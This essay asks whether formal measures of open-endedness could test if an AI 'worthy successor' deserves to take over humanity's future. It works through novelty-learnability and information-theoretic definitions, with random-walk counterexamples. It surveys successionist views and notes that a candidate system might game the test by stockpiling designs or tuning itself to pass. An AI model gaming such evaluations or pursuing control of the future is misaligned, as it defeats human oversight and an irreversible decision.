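# Formal measures of open-endedness as tests of whether an AI successor would be valuable

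## The successor criterion and what testing it would require

A worthy successor is a hypothetical artificial intelligence so good that humanity should be willing to let it take over the future. The term comes from Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts The Trajectory, an interview series about what should come after humanity. Researchers in machine learning and in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media) call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things without settling down, and several of them have written formal measures of open-endedness. Some people who could accept an AI successor describe what would make it worthy in similar terms, which raises the question of whether a measure of open-endedness could also serve as a test of worthiness.

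### The worthy successor

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He argued that if AI could carry the flame much further, with experiences of bliss and forms of moral value that no human could dream of, humans should let it.

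People who would welcome such a handover are called successionists, and their reasons differ. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. Others discuss the idea with conditions. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella interviews the British cosmologist, who sees humanity as a stepping stone, and the episode's title makes stepping aside depend on whether the machines are conscious. In *Joe Carlsmith*, Faggella talks to a philosopher for whom the "successor" is a wiser, AI-powered civilization.

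Opponents mostly refuse to compare the value of humans with that of a successor. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts building a worthy AI successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be "better". The Vox reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

Weaver Weinbaum, an independent researcher who founded the company NuNet, holds the version of the idea closest to open-endedness. According to the notes for The Trajectory's *Weaver Weinbaum* (2026), he thinks intelligence should "expand the space of possible goals and values," not merely optimize for goals set in advance. Combining this view with Faggella's flame gives a criterion that one can at least try to test, called here the successor criterion, which holds that an AI successor is worthy to the degree that it keeps expanding the capacity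 to value. The criterion is a reconstruction, and neither man is committed to this wording.

More "capacity to value" could mean more beings who value something, beings who can each value more kinds of thing, or new goals, whoever or whatever has them. Faggella's flame requires experience, so a machine that feels nothing does not carry it. Weinbaum's wording requires goals and values, and it is much less clear that those depend on a mind that feels anything.

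*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) gives some of the background to Weinbaum's view. Weinbaum and Veitas start from a standard definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and object that it applies only to agents that already have goals. They want intelligence to include the process that produces agents, goals and values, which they call open-ended intelligence. Their example is the price of a good in a large market, which varies between vendors at first and settles as buyers and sellers exchange information.

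In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the decentralized AI project SingularityNET, describes two drives that an open-ended intelligence has to combine. These are individuation, which is staying a robust and distinct individual, and self-transcendence, which is growing into something that one's present self could not understand. The two conflict, and he thinks the conflict is essential. He adds a wider goal of making both possible for all systems. He argues that an intelligence with these aims would never cover the universe with paperclips, since doing so would destroy its own individuality. The essay doesn't argue for replacing humans, but its wider goal is close to what the successor criterion would reward.

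### Why a measure, and whether anyone has proposed one

"Worthy" is a vague word. If humans hand control to a system that turns out to be unworthy, they may no longer have the power to reverse the decision, and in the extreme case nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Advocates of succession have as much reason to worry about this as anyone. Faggella does not welcome every successor, and his conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (2026) has a part on succession scenarios to avoid. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, but only if they reflect on their own values and have been thoroughly tested.

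The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* describes one informal test, the "Shakespeare test", of whether a future civilization could still appreciate Shakespeare's works. This tests likeness to us, so it will not persuade someone who expects forms of value beyond human imagination. Two people could also disagree indefinitely about whether a given machine had passed. A formal measure would at least specify what they disagreed about, and it would let them compare two candidates, or one candidate at two times.

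No advocate of succession appears to have proposed using a measure of open-endedness to test a successor. At least one sympathetic reader of Faggella has noted in an online discussion that his ideas are related to open-endedness research, but did not suggest a measure. A few formal proposals come close to such a test.

Weinbaum and Veitas give a formula for the open-ended intelligence at work in a population $P$ of interacting agents at time $t$:

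$$Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}(I_t(P), OC_t(P))$$

Here $I$ stands for integration, roughly how far the agents' behavior hangs together, and $OC$ for operational complexity, roughly how many distinct behaviors the whole population can show. Both are necessary, because a population whose agents all go their own way has the most possible behaviors but no coordination, a case they call stupid, while one whose agents all do the same thing is perfectly integrated but dull. They describe the formula as conceptual, and as written it does not specify how much of one quantity makes up for a shortage of the other. They also admit that it can miss whether influence runs both ways between the agents, which their theory requires. The formula measures intelligence and does not address whether the population deserves to inherit anything.

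Goertzel is more doubtful about formal measures. In 2020, on his blog Multiverse According to Ben, he suggested approximating open-ended intelligence by Pareto-optimality across many objectives, the condition that no objective can improve without another getting worse, but said that this did not fully capture it. In the later essay, he writes that open-ended intelligence by its nature eludes formalization, but offers a rough attempt. An observer picks out a chain of systems, each a continuation of the one before. The chain's intelligence is judged by how complex its surroundings are and how complex its interactions with them are, since a simple system would not last long in complex surroundings. This describes a line of successors, and it is the closest he comes to a test for one. But the observer may add any other criteria it cares about, so the result depends heavily on the choice of observer.

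The closest thing to a formal measure of *value* comes from outside this circle, in Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics*, which looks for an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. They argue that living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories have intrinsic value because each has a long computational history. To measure this, they recommend the computer scientist Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly how long a computer takes to produce an object from its shortest description. A page of random letters is shallow because its shortest description is the page itself, which is quick to copy. A page of one repeated letter is also shallow because its short description takes little time to run. Vidal and Delahaye want to preserve and multiply deep things, which is different from asking who should be in charge of the future,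 but a successionist could use the same measure.

### Open-endedness, artifacts and observers

An open-ended process keeps producing new things of some relevant kind without settling down. Most processes do settle. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there, and a program that searches for the shortest delivery route stops once it finds a good one. The standard example of an open-ended process is biological evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, suggest viewing life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm, which began with something like one simple cell and went on to produce photosynthesis, bird flight and human intelligence. Technology is the other familiar example. The bicycle needed the wheel, the chain and the rubber tire, and each invention gives later inventors new parts to use and new problems to solve.

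The words "of some relevant kind" matter because a measure has to specify what sort of novelty counts. A machine that prints random digits never repeats itself for long, but nobody would compare it to evolution. Stanley and Lehman had to make this choice for their novelty search algorithm. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a walking robot keeps the candidates that walk best. Novelty search ignores how well they walk and keeps the ones that move differently from any candidate before them. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that could, and on average they walked significantly better than robots a conventional algorithm had bred for walking. This result depended on people choosing to compare gaits rather than, say, the exact settings of each robot's controller.

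An *artifact* is any item that a system produces and an observer can examine, such as a design, an organism, a theorem or a policy for playing a game. An *observer* is anything that predicts a system's artifacts and learns from them, such as a person, a scientific community or a computer program. (Goertzel's observer need only supply a context.) Observers differ in what they find new. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a bicycle with gears for climbing hills, which is an innovation only where there are hills and people who want to climb them. They conclude that measuring open-endedness may be partly subjective, but they don't see this as a reason to give up on measuring it.

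### Four requirements

A measure of open-endedness could be perfectly good for research and useless for choosing a successor. For that job it needs to meet four requirements:

1. An assessor can compute it from limited data.
2. The candidate has no say in how it is defined.
3. It rises and falls with what makes a successor worthy, which on the criterion is the expansion of the capacity to value.
4. A candidate cannot easily raise its score by trickery.

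Limited data is a problem because the word "keeps" makes the criterion a claim about an endless future, while whoever decides on a handover will have watched the candidate for only a finite time, perhaps a few months. More fundamentally, some measures are uncomputable. Logical depth, for example, depends on an object's shortest description, which no general procedure can find for every object. In a preprint on computational approaches to ethics, Hector Zenil defends uncomputable frameworks for the direction and "open-ended meaning" they provide, and proposes constrained versions for nearer decisions. A successor test would have to use a constrained version, so it would matter a great deal what the constraint leaves out.

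A measure that depends on an observer can still be independent of the candidate, provided that people choose the observer beforehand and don't change it. But if, as Weinbaum and Veitas claim, values are products of the process, a really open-ended successor would have values of its own. Including those values in the measure would let the successor judge itself, while excluding them would mean judging it by present human taste. In *Lee Spector*, Faggella and Spector, an evolutionary-computation researcher, discuss why future intelligences may be difficult for present-day humans to understand. A human observer could therefore mistake something valuable for noise.

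The proposal looks weakest on the requirement that the measure track worthiness. The criterion is about *valuers*, the beings for whom things can be good or bad, while the measures apply to products. Products can be evidence about the beings behind them. A new style of music usually means that somebody enjoys it, but that inference relies on musicians so far having been people. Evolution, the standard example of open-endedness, gives reason for caution. It has no mind, and for most of its history, as far as anyone knows, it produced only microbes that could not care about anything. It did eventually produce creatures who care, so an advocate could fairly reply that open-endedness is how valuers come about. But that makes it a possible source of value, which can run for billions of years before it yields any. Even a perfect measure of what observers find interesting would leave open whether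 interest implies value.

The simplest way to trick the test requires no intelligence. If the measure is the raw amount of information in the artifacts, random noise gets the top score. A cleverer candidate could stockpile designs and release them one at a time, so that a finished process looked like a continuing one. Because control of the future would be at stake, developers would tune their systems to the test, and a capable system might tune itself to pass.

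### Three test cases

Three imaginary successors help to show where a measure goes wrong, because they pull apart things that usually come together.

The first is a factory that copies one device forever. The device may be as complex as a living cell, but the factory contains no valuers and makes nothing new after the first copy. The successor criterion assigns the factory no value, and a usable measure should do the same.

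The next case is an unconscious theorem-prover that never stops proving new results, each building on earlier ones. A mathematician who watched it would keep learning for as long as she lived, but there is no mathematician. By the flame argument this successor is worthless, since nothing in its world experiences anything. Weinbaum's wording is harder to apply, and the machine might even pass if setting itself new theorems to prove counts as having new goals. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks that valuing requires a subject, and should want that requirement written into the criterion.

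The last case is a happy, conscious society that no longer invents anything. Its members love each other, enjoy their food and their old songs, and keep their population steady. Their lives are full of value to them, but the society has stopped expanding the capacity to value, so the criterion ranks it low. A measure that also ranks it low matches the criterion. If that ranking seems wrong, the problem is with the criterion, and improving the measure won't fix it.

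## Novelty and learnability for an observer

The formal definition of open-endedness closest to the successor criterion comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). It defines a system as open-ended from the perspective of an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts the system produces is both novel and learnable. They wrote the definition to support their argument that an AI able to beat humans at a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended, not to judge whether an AI successor would be valuable.

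They illustrate this with a research student who reads another lab's papers. If she knew only Newtonian mechanics, she would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics more surprising, and present-day particle physics far beyond her. But each paper she reads helps her anticipate the next, so she can still follow the work as it moves further from what she used to know.

### The two conditions

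A system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them uses a statistical model to predict any later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error of that prediction, so $\ell(3,10)$ is the error in predicting the tenth artifact after seeing only three. Because the system's output may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, which one could estimate by running many identical copies of the system and averaging their losses.

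The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, then for every artifact that comes later, there is a still later one that she would predict even worse. The artifacts need not get harder to predict at every step.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

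Learnability means that an observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the history that precedes it. Novelty instead concerns how well an observer with fixed knowledge predicts artifacts further in the future. Learnability has to hold for every artifact and every pair of starting points, so a single exception disqualifies a system.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) require much less in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later generate something new from that observer's perspective. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct things, because there is always another new one to come. But the observer decides what counts as new. Sigaud and colleagues admit that this lets in trivial cases, such as an agent whose goal is to count to $N$, for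 larger and larger $N$. They suggest that a demanding observer could insist on things that are "substantially new", or on new kinds of goal as well as new goals.

Counting also shows that open-endedness, as Hughes and colleagues define it, depends on the observer. An observer who has noticed the rule predicts every number exactly, so her loss is always zero and neither condition holds. Another observer always guesses that later numbers will equal the last one she saw, and her loss is the square of her error. From step 3, her loss is 49 on step 10 and 64 on step 11. From step 5, her loss on step 10 is only 25. Her loss grows for later steps and shrinks as she sees more, so both conditions hold and counting is open-ended for her.

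### Two noisy televisions

A well-known problem in research on machine curiosity is that an agent rewarded for being surprised will learn to watch television static, because static is always surprising. Hughes and colleagues use this example to show that their definition of open-endedness excludes noise.

It is easiest to check with a television that has one pixel. Suppose its brightness varies at random around some fixed average, with a variance of 1, and the loss is again the squared error. The observer doesn't know the average, so she guesses the mean of the frames she has seen. Her expected loss on any later frame is then $1 + 1/t$, which is 2 after one frame, 1.25 after four and 1.01 after a hundred. The television is learnable forever, although there is less and less left to learn. But $T$ doesn't appear in $1 + 1/t$. An observer who stops learning finds frame 11 exactly as hard as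 frame 10, and frame one million no harder, so the television isn't novel. (Hughes and colleagues write that it loses its novelty once the observer's model has converged. By their formula it never had any.)

In their other example, somebody with a remote control keeps switching the television to a random kind of noise. They say that the observer "may experience novelty" at each change, but that the old channels are unrelated to the next one, so watching more of them doesn't generally reduce her loss, and the system is not learnable. They are right about learnability, but the system is novel only if the channels keep getting stranger. If all the channels are equally strange on average, an observer who has stopped learning does equally badly on every channel after the next change, and the strict condition for novelty fails.

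### A random walk passes both conditions

In a simple random walk, a counter moves up by one each time a fair coin lands heads and down by one each time it lands tails. The artifact is the counter's position after each toss.

The best forecast of any later position is the current position, because the next tosses are as likely to move the counter up as down. Each toss between the forecast and the artifact adds 1 to the expected squared error, so

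$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T - t$$

Here are some values:

| Observer has seen | Error on step 10 | Error on step 11 | Error on step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers rise along every row, as novelty requires, and fall down every column, as learnability requires. The formula guarantees both patterns for all other steps, so a machine that tosses a coin and keeps a tally is open-ended without limit under the definition.

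Hughes and colleagues don't discuss random walks, and no later paper appears to either, so they haven't had an opportunity to answer this objection, which rests only on the arithmetic above. In *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition with the same two inequalities and state that it excludes systems with unintelligible artifacts, such as television noise. The definition excludes the television that Hughes and colleagues describe, but not all noise.

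A television showing static can also pass if the static gets steadily stronger. Suppose the variance of its single pixel is 1 in the first frame, 2 in the second and so on, around a fixed average that the observer is trying to estimate. If she gives noisier frames less weight, every frame improves her estimate. Her expected loss on frame 10 is 11 after she has seen one frame, 10.67 after two and 10.44 after five, so the television is learnable. It is also novel because later frames are noisier.

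This definition goes wrong because novelty can simply mean that the far future is harder to forecast than the near future, and learnability can simply mean that recent news is more useful than old news. Both are roughly true of share prices. The observer of the random walk knows the rule before the first toss, and after that she learns only where the counter is.

### Possible repairs

Hughes and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they write that taking the expectation collapses the uncertainty due to chance, and that in practice it may help to subtract an estimate of this uncertainty from the loss. Taking the expectation isn't enough for the random walk, because the average error still grows the further ahead the observer predicts. Subtraction works if she subtracts all the unavoidable error, which is $T - t$. The adjusted loss is then always zero, so the walk fails both conditions.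 If she subtracts only the noise in a single toss, the adjusted loss is $T - t - 1$ and the walk still passes.

So the observer has to know which part of her ignorance is permanent. This is easy with a coin toss but much harder with a successor's output, which she may mistake for noise.

In their Appendix A.2, on subtleties of the definition, the authors also concede that learnability is a strict condition and offer a version that they consider weaker. It need only be improbable, with a probability below some small number $\delta$, that a longer history leaves the prediction no better:

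$$\mathbb{P}(\ell(t',T) \geq \ell(t,T)) < \delta$$

This version would exclude the random walk. Suppose an observer forecasts step 10 from step 3 and again from step 5. Half the time, the two tosses in between cancel out and the forecasts are identical. In half of the remaining cases, the later forecast happens to be no better. The probability that the later forecast is no better is therefore 3/4, which is not small. But this version depends on single outcomes rather than averages, so luck counts against a system. A process in which chance plays a large part would usually fail, and that probably includes the history of science.

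Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, help explain why the walk passes the test. They want to reward an AI agent for exploring, ideally by the information each observation gives about the fixed rules of the environment. They show that using surprise as the reward adds pure noise to this quantity. They also propose a reward, closer to learnability, that measures how much one observation improves predictions of all later ones. This reward avoids the noise but also includes the direct influence of one state on the next.

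According to their formulas, each toss has a surprise of one bit for an observer who knows that the coin is fair, and all of it is noise. Knowing the new position improves her later predictions by half a bit, entirely because the next position depends on this one. She gains no information about the rules.

They also prove that, across a broad class of environments, no reward built from a finite number of prediction errors can always equal the information about the rules. Their theorem concerns rewards for training agents, so it doesn't apply directly to the definition. But novelty and learnability only compare prediction errors, so I suspect that no small change to the inequalities will remove the problem. The obvious alternative is to require that the observer's beliefs about the rules keep changing. Computing this requires an explicit space of possible rules. Elmoznino and colleagues point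 out that this is difficult in rich environments whose structure is unknown, and a successor would surely be such an environment.

### The compression version

Hughes and colleagues give an alternative definition in their Appendix B, which replaces prediction with compression. Here the observer has a code that turns any artifact into a string of zeros and ones, and the code depends on the history $h_t$ that she has seen so far. Write $|C_{h_t}(X_T)|$ for the length of the string. The system is novel if

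$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad |C_{h_t}(X_{T'})| > |C_{h_t}(X_T)|$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad |C_{h_{t'}}(X_T)| < |C_{h_t}(X_T)|$$

So there is always a later artifact that takes longer to describe in the old code, and knowing more of the history always makes a given artifact quicker to describe. Two chess players, for example, can describe a position to each other in far fewer words than they would need with a beginner. The definition also extends to observers who may reconstruct an artifact with some error. Each artifact then has a curve of the number of bits against the error, which must get worse for later artifacts and better with more history.

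They conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under appropriate conditions. As written, the definitions are very different. The compression version requires every extra artifact in the history to shorten the description of artifact 1,000, and because the length of a string is a whole number, each must shorten it by at least one bit. Someone who has seen only the first artifact therefore needs at least 998 bits to describe artifact 1,000. The random walk's position after 999 further tosses has only about six bits of information, so the compression version excludes it.

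The whole-number requirement also bears on Elmoznino and colleagues' suspicion that the novelty condition is redundant. They reason that an observer can keep learning only if she keeps meeting things she couldn't predict. This is true in the compression version, because descriptions that shrink by at least one bit at every step must start out longer and longer. It is true in the prediction version only if the improvement doesn't fade. For example, the one-pixel television, with its loss of $1 + 1/t$, is always learnable but never novel.

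But the compression version may well be too strict for any real system. Every paper the student reads would have to save her at least one bit on every later paper, even those on unrelated subjects. One could relax it by using averages and allowing fractions of a bit, but then the random walk would qualify again. Describing its position takes 1 bit on average one toss ahead, 1.5 bits two tosses ahead and about 1.81 bits three tosses ahead, so each further position observed saves a fraction of a bit.

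### The loss decides what is interesting

Neither condition explicitly requires the artifacts to be interesting. In the paper, the observer's choice of loss function represents what is interesting. The parts of an artifact that matter are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. A research student will probably ignore a paper's font and study its new method closely, so her loss counts mistakes about the method but not about the font.

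The choice can determine whether the same system counts as open-ended. The coin-tossing machine is open-ended if the observer records the counter's position, but not if she records each toss as $+1$ or $-1$. Anyone who knows the starting point can work out either record from the other. But the observer's expected squared error on any future toss is always 1, whatever she has seen and however far ahead she looks, so neither novelty nor learnability holds for tosses.

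Hughes and colleagues put one limit on the choice of loss. The observer must fix it in advance, without knowing the system, because otherwise she could throw away the real artifacts, invent her own, and find those novel and learnable. This meets the requirement that a candidate has no say in its own test. But it leaves open which loss to choose, and different observers will choose differently and learn at different rates. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both novel and learnable, but not to a mouse, which can't learn from them, or to a superintelligent alien, which already knows it all.

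The definition therefore measures a successor's value only if the person who writes the loss has already put value into it. In principle, she could do this. The artifacts could be records of what the members of a society care about, and the loss could count only mistakes about what they care about. An open-ended society would then be one that kept coming to value things in ways an outsider could not have foreseen but could come to understand. This is much closer to the successor criterion than counting theorems is. But to build such a loss, she would need a way to find out whether an alien machine cares about anything, and the definition does not provide one.

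Even in ordinary engineering, the two conditions leave out a lot that people want. Hughes and colleagues themselves worry that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at its task.

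### AlphaGo, AdA and foundation models

Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. The artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy during training. On their account, the strategies are novel to expert players because they include winning moves that a professional would be very unlikely to make. The strategies are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play improve their results against it. AlphaGo also keeps finding strategies that beat even people who have studied the earlier ones. An observer who already knew perfect play would find none of the strategies novel, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

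AdA is an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The training procedure favors tasks from which the agent has the most to learn, so it gains abilities in an order that a human can follow. After about a month of training, however, novelty begins to level off, which an assessor who watched for only three weeks would not have seen. "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" attributes this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and calls AdA "finitely" open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month.

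The paper concluded in 2024 that foundation models were not open-ended for any observer able to model their training data. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as language models, trained on an enormous body of data. The reasoning is the same as for the noisy television. If the data come from a fixed distribution, and the distribution is learnable (as it must be, because the model learned it), then an observer will eventually learn it too and find nothing new. People might still find a model open-ended for a long time, but only because they can't remember enough.

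They described two ways around this limit, however. Developers retrain their models on new data, so the distribution isn't really fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, the text it receives as input, so a system could feed the model's earlier results back to it and use an outside check to decide which are valid. FunSearch, which they cite, already evolved programs that represented new mathematical knowledge, though only in specific domains.

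By 2026 much of the work had moved in this direction. Sheth and colleagues describe foundation models as components of agents that explore, use tools and improve themselves over long periods, and list several systems for scientific discovery. Zhu and Van Roy cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* on automating AI research from end to end. It would have been a serious mistake to take the 2024 verdict to mean that AI couldn't discover anything new.

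A model can fail the novelty test even if everything it produces is new. Imagine a fixed model that answers every request independently, and suppose that each answer is a correct theorem nobody has seen before. An observer who stopped learning would find each theorem as hard to predict, on average, as the one before, so the model would not be novel under the formula, for the same reason that TV static isn't. The definition favors discoveries that build on one another and move further away from where they started. A system that keeps its results and works from them could make such discoveries, unlike a fixed model that answers each question independently.

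The number of discoveries doesn't show whether today's systems are open-ended. Someone would have to check whether knowing the earlier results helps an observer predict the later ones, and whether the later ones keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stopped reading. Sheth and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "fully open-ended AI systems are not yet widely deployed", although they saw early signs of similar behavior in autonomous agents.

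### The three test cases

The factory that copies one device forever fails the test, as it should. An observer who has examined the first device predicts all the others perfectly, so the loss stays at zero and can neither rise, as novelty requires, nor fall, as learnability requires. But the factory could easily cheat. If it stamped each device with a number that moved up or down by one on a coin toss, and the observer's loss included the stamp, the stamps alone would make the factory novel and learnable.

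The unconscious theorem-prover passes if the observer is a mathematician whose loss concerns the content of the theorems. Each result builds on earlier ones, so reading the earlier ones helps her predict the later ones, and the results move further from what she could have foreseen at the start. She may not be able to keep up forever. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading through Wikipedia who eventually runs out of memory, forgets what a derivative is, and then finds the article on the chain rule harder than it would have been. If the same happened to the mathematician, the prover would stop being open-ended for her even though it hadn't changed. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the prover feels or wants anything, so anyone who accepts Faggella's flame argument must count any pass as a serious false positive.

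The happy society that no longer invents anything fails the test if the artifacts are its songs, recipes and tools, since someone who knows them all can no longer be surprised. This agrees with the successor criterion. But suppose two evenly matched villages play a game every year, with no draws, and the assessor looks at the running difference in their wins. This difference is a random walk, so a society that has invented nothing for a thousand years would count as open-ended on the basis of these results. And if the assessor looks at the songs instead, a miserable society that sang the same songs every year would get the same score as the happy one.

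## Information that earns more reward

Someone who watches the coin-tossing machine can predict its tally better with every toss, but the knowledge will never be useful to her. Zhu and Van Roy object that novelty and learnability ignore whether an agent gets better at anything, and they propose counting only the information an agent needs to earn more reward.

The setting is a bandit, a simple kind of learning problem named after slot machines. In each round an agent chooses an action, called an "arm", receives a reward and learns from it. The rewards depend on a fixed fact about the environment, written $\theta$, which the agent doesn't know at the start. Its actions never change the environment, so every round offers the same choices.

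Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, give an example that led up to the proposal. Every day a geometry teacher lets a student recite as many digits of π as she likes. He pays her if they are all correct and fines her if any is wrong, and both sums rise with the number of digits. If the payments have an upper limit, she should eventually stop guessing new digits and recite the ones she knows forever. For a version with unlimited payments, Arumugam and colleagues prove that she does worse than she could if she stops guessing new digits for good or if she always guesses. Zhu and Van Roy show, however, that unlimited reward is neither sufficient nor necessary for open-endedness.

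### The bit-equivalent

Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. The mutual information between an environment and an action is how much, on average, an outsider would learn about the environment by seeing only the action. An agent whose actions don't depend on its environment scores zero.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Guessing earns 0.5 on average and needs no information. Always choosing the right door needs one bit, or 0.69 nats (Zhu and Van Roy use nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing the right door three times out of four needs only 0.13 nats, so raising the average reward from 0.75 to 1 takes about four times as much information as raising it from 0.5 to 0.75.

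The bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information that makes it possible to earn $\rho$ on average:

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$$

Here $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward from action $A$ in environment $\theta$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information. The formula takes the smallest value over every way of choosing actions that earns enough reward. In the example, $B_{0.5}$ is 0, $B_{0.75}$ is 0.13 and $B_1$ is 0.69.

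Russo and Van Roy (2018) had already argued, in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, that an agent short of time should look for a nearly optimal action, because finding the best one can take far more information. They connected this to rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe something to within a given error. The bit-equivalent involves the same kind of trade-off, but between bits and reward instead of bits and accuracy.

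To score an agent, Zhu and Van Roy take its expected reward at each step, convert it to a bit-equivalent, and average over the $T$ steps so far. If $\rho_1$ is the expected reward at the first step, $\rho_2$ at the second and so on, the score is

$$\frac{B_{\rho_1} + B_{\rho_2} + \dots + B_{\rho_T}}{T}$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to $T$, and an agent achieves open-ended learning if its own average grows that fast. A test of a successor would need to use the condition on the agent, because an environment can be open-ended even if the machine in it does nothing.

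The score depends only on the environment and the reward earned. An agent that has a lot of information but earns little reward gets a low score.

### Why ordinary bandits fail

An agent can't use more information than it has collected, so the total information in its history limits its score. In many standard bandits this total grows too slowly.

In a linear bandit, an action is a list of $d$ numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The agent has to learn the $d$ weights. If the noise follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise), the agent learns a lot from the first measurements, and later ones only refine its estimates. With ten independent weights, each with a variance of 1, noise with the same variance, and actions of length at most 1, Zhu and Van Roy's formula limits the agent to 35 nats of information in a thousand steps and 70 in a million. A bandit with a finite number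 of arms and Gaussian noise fails the test for the same reason.

In a Gaussian process bandit, the actions fill a continuous region, and testing one action also gives information about nearby ones. There can be infinitely many features to learn, but under the standard assumptions their sizes add up to a finite total. All but a limited number are therefore too small to matter much, and the information gained per step falls toward zero.

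Collecting information faster doesn't necessarily raise the score. Suppose each of ten slot machines always pays its own fixed amount, a random number between 0 and 1. One pull shows a machine's payout to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But identifying the best of ten machines never takes more than $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, so the score can't rise above that.

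An infinite number of arms doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. In a city with endless restaurants of unrelated quality, a diner who has eaten $T$ dinners knows at most $T$ restaurants, so naming the best takes at most $\ln T$ nats, which is 13.8 after a million dinners. The bound holds even if restaurant quality has no upper limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove it for restaurants whose quality follows one common distribution, and suspect that independence alone rules out open-endedness.

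### The insatiable linear bandit

Their own example of an open-ended environment also has infinitely many independent parts, but the agent can combine them. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise.

Turning on an untested switch loses 1 unit of reward on average, but about 16% of switches have a positive value. An agent that knew the values and turned on exactly the positive ones would earn about 0.083 per switch, averaged over the whole row. Its choices would carry about 0.44 nats of information per switch, so earning one unit of reward takes at most about 5.3 nats.

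A stricter rule is cheaper, as the arithmetic for three cutoffs shows:

| Turn on switches worth more than | Reward per switch in the row | Nats per switch in the row | Nats per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.437 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.109 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0103 | 3.3 |

Zhu and Van Roy prove that every rule needs at least 2 nats per unit of reward, because raising the average of a bell curve with variance 1 by an amount $m$ takes at least $m^2/2$ nats. An agent can get as close to 2 as it likes, but to do so it has to turn on a tiny fraction of a very long row, with some randomness, so that the switches it picks are worth 1 on average. That raises their average by 2, from −1 to 1, which takes 2 nats for each unit earned. So the exact bit-equivalent in this environment is $2\rho$, and the rule of keeping every positive switch uses more than two and a half times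 the necessary information.

The score can then grow in proportion to time. If there is no noise, an agent can test one new switch per round and keep the good ones. After $t$ tests its expected reward per round is about $0.083t - 1$, which is negative at first, reaches zero after 12 tests, and is 7.3 after 100 and 82 after 1,000. The bit-equivalents of those last two rewards are about 15 and 165 nats. The restaurant-goer's score stalls because he can't eat the best parts of every restaurant at once, whereas this agent keeps each good switch while it looks for the next.

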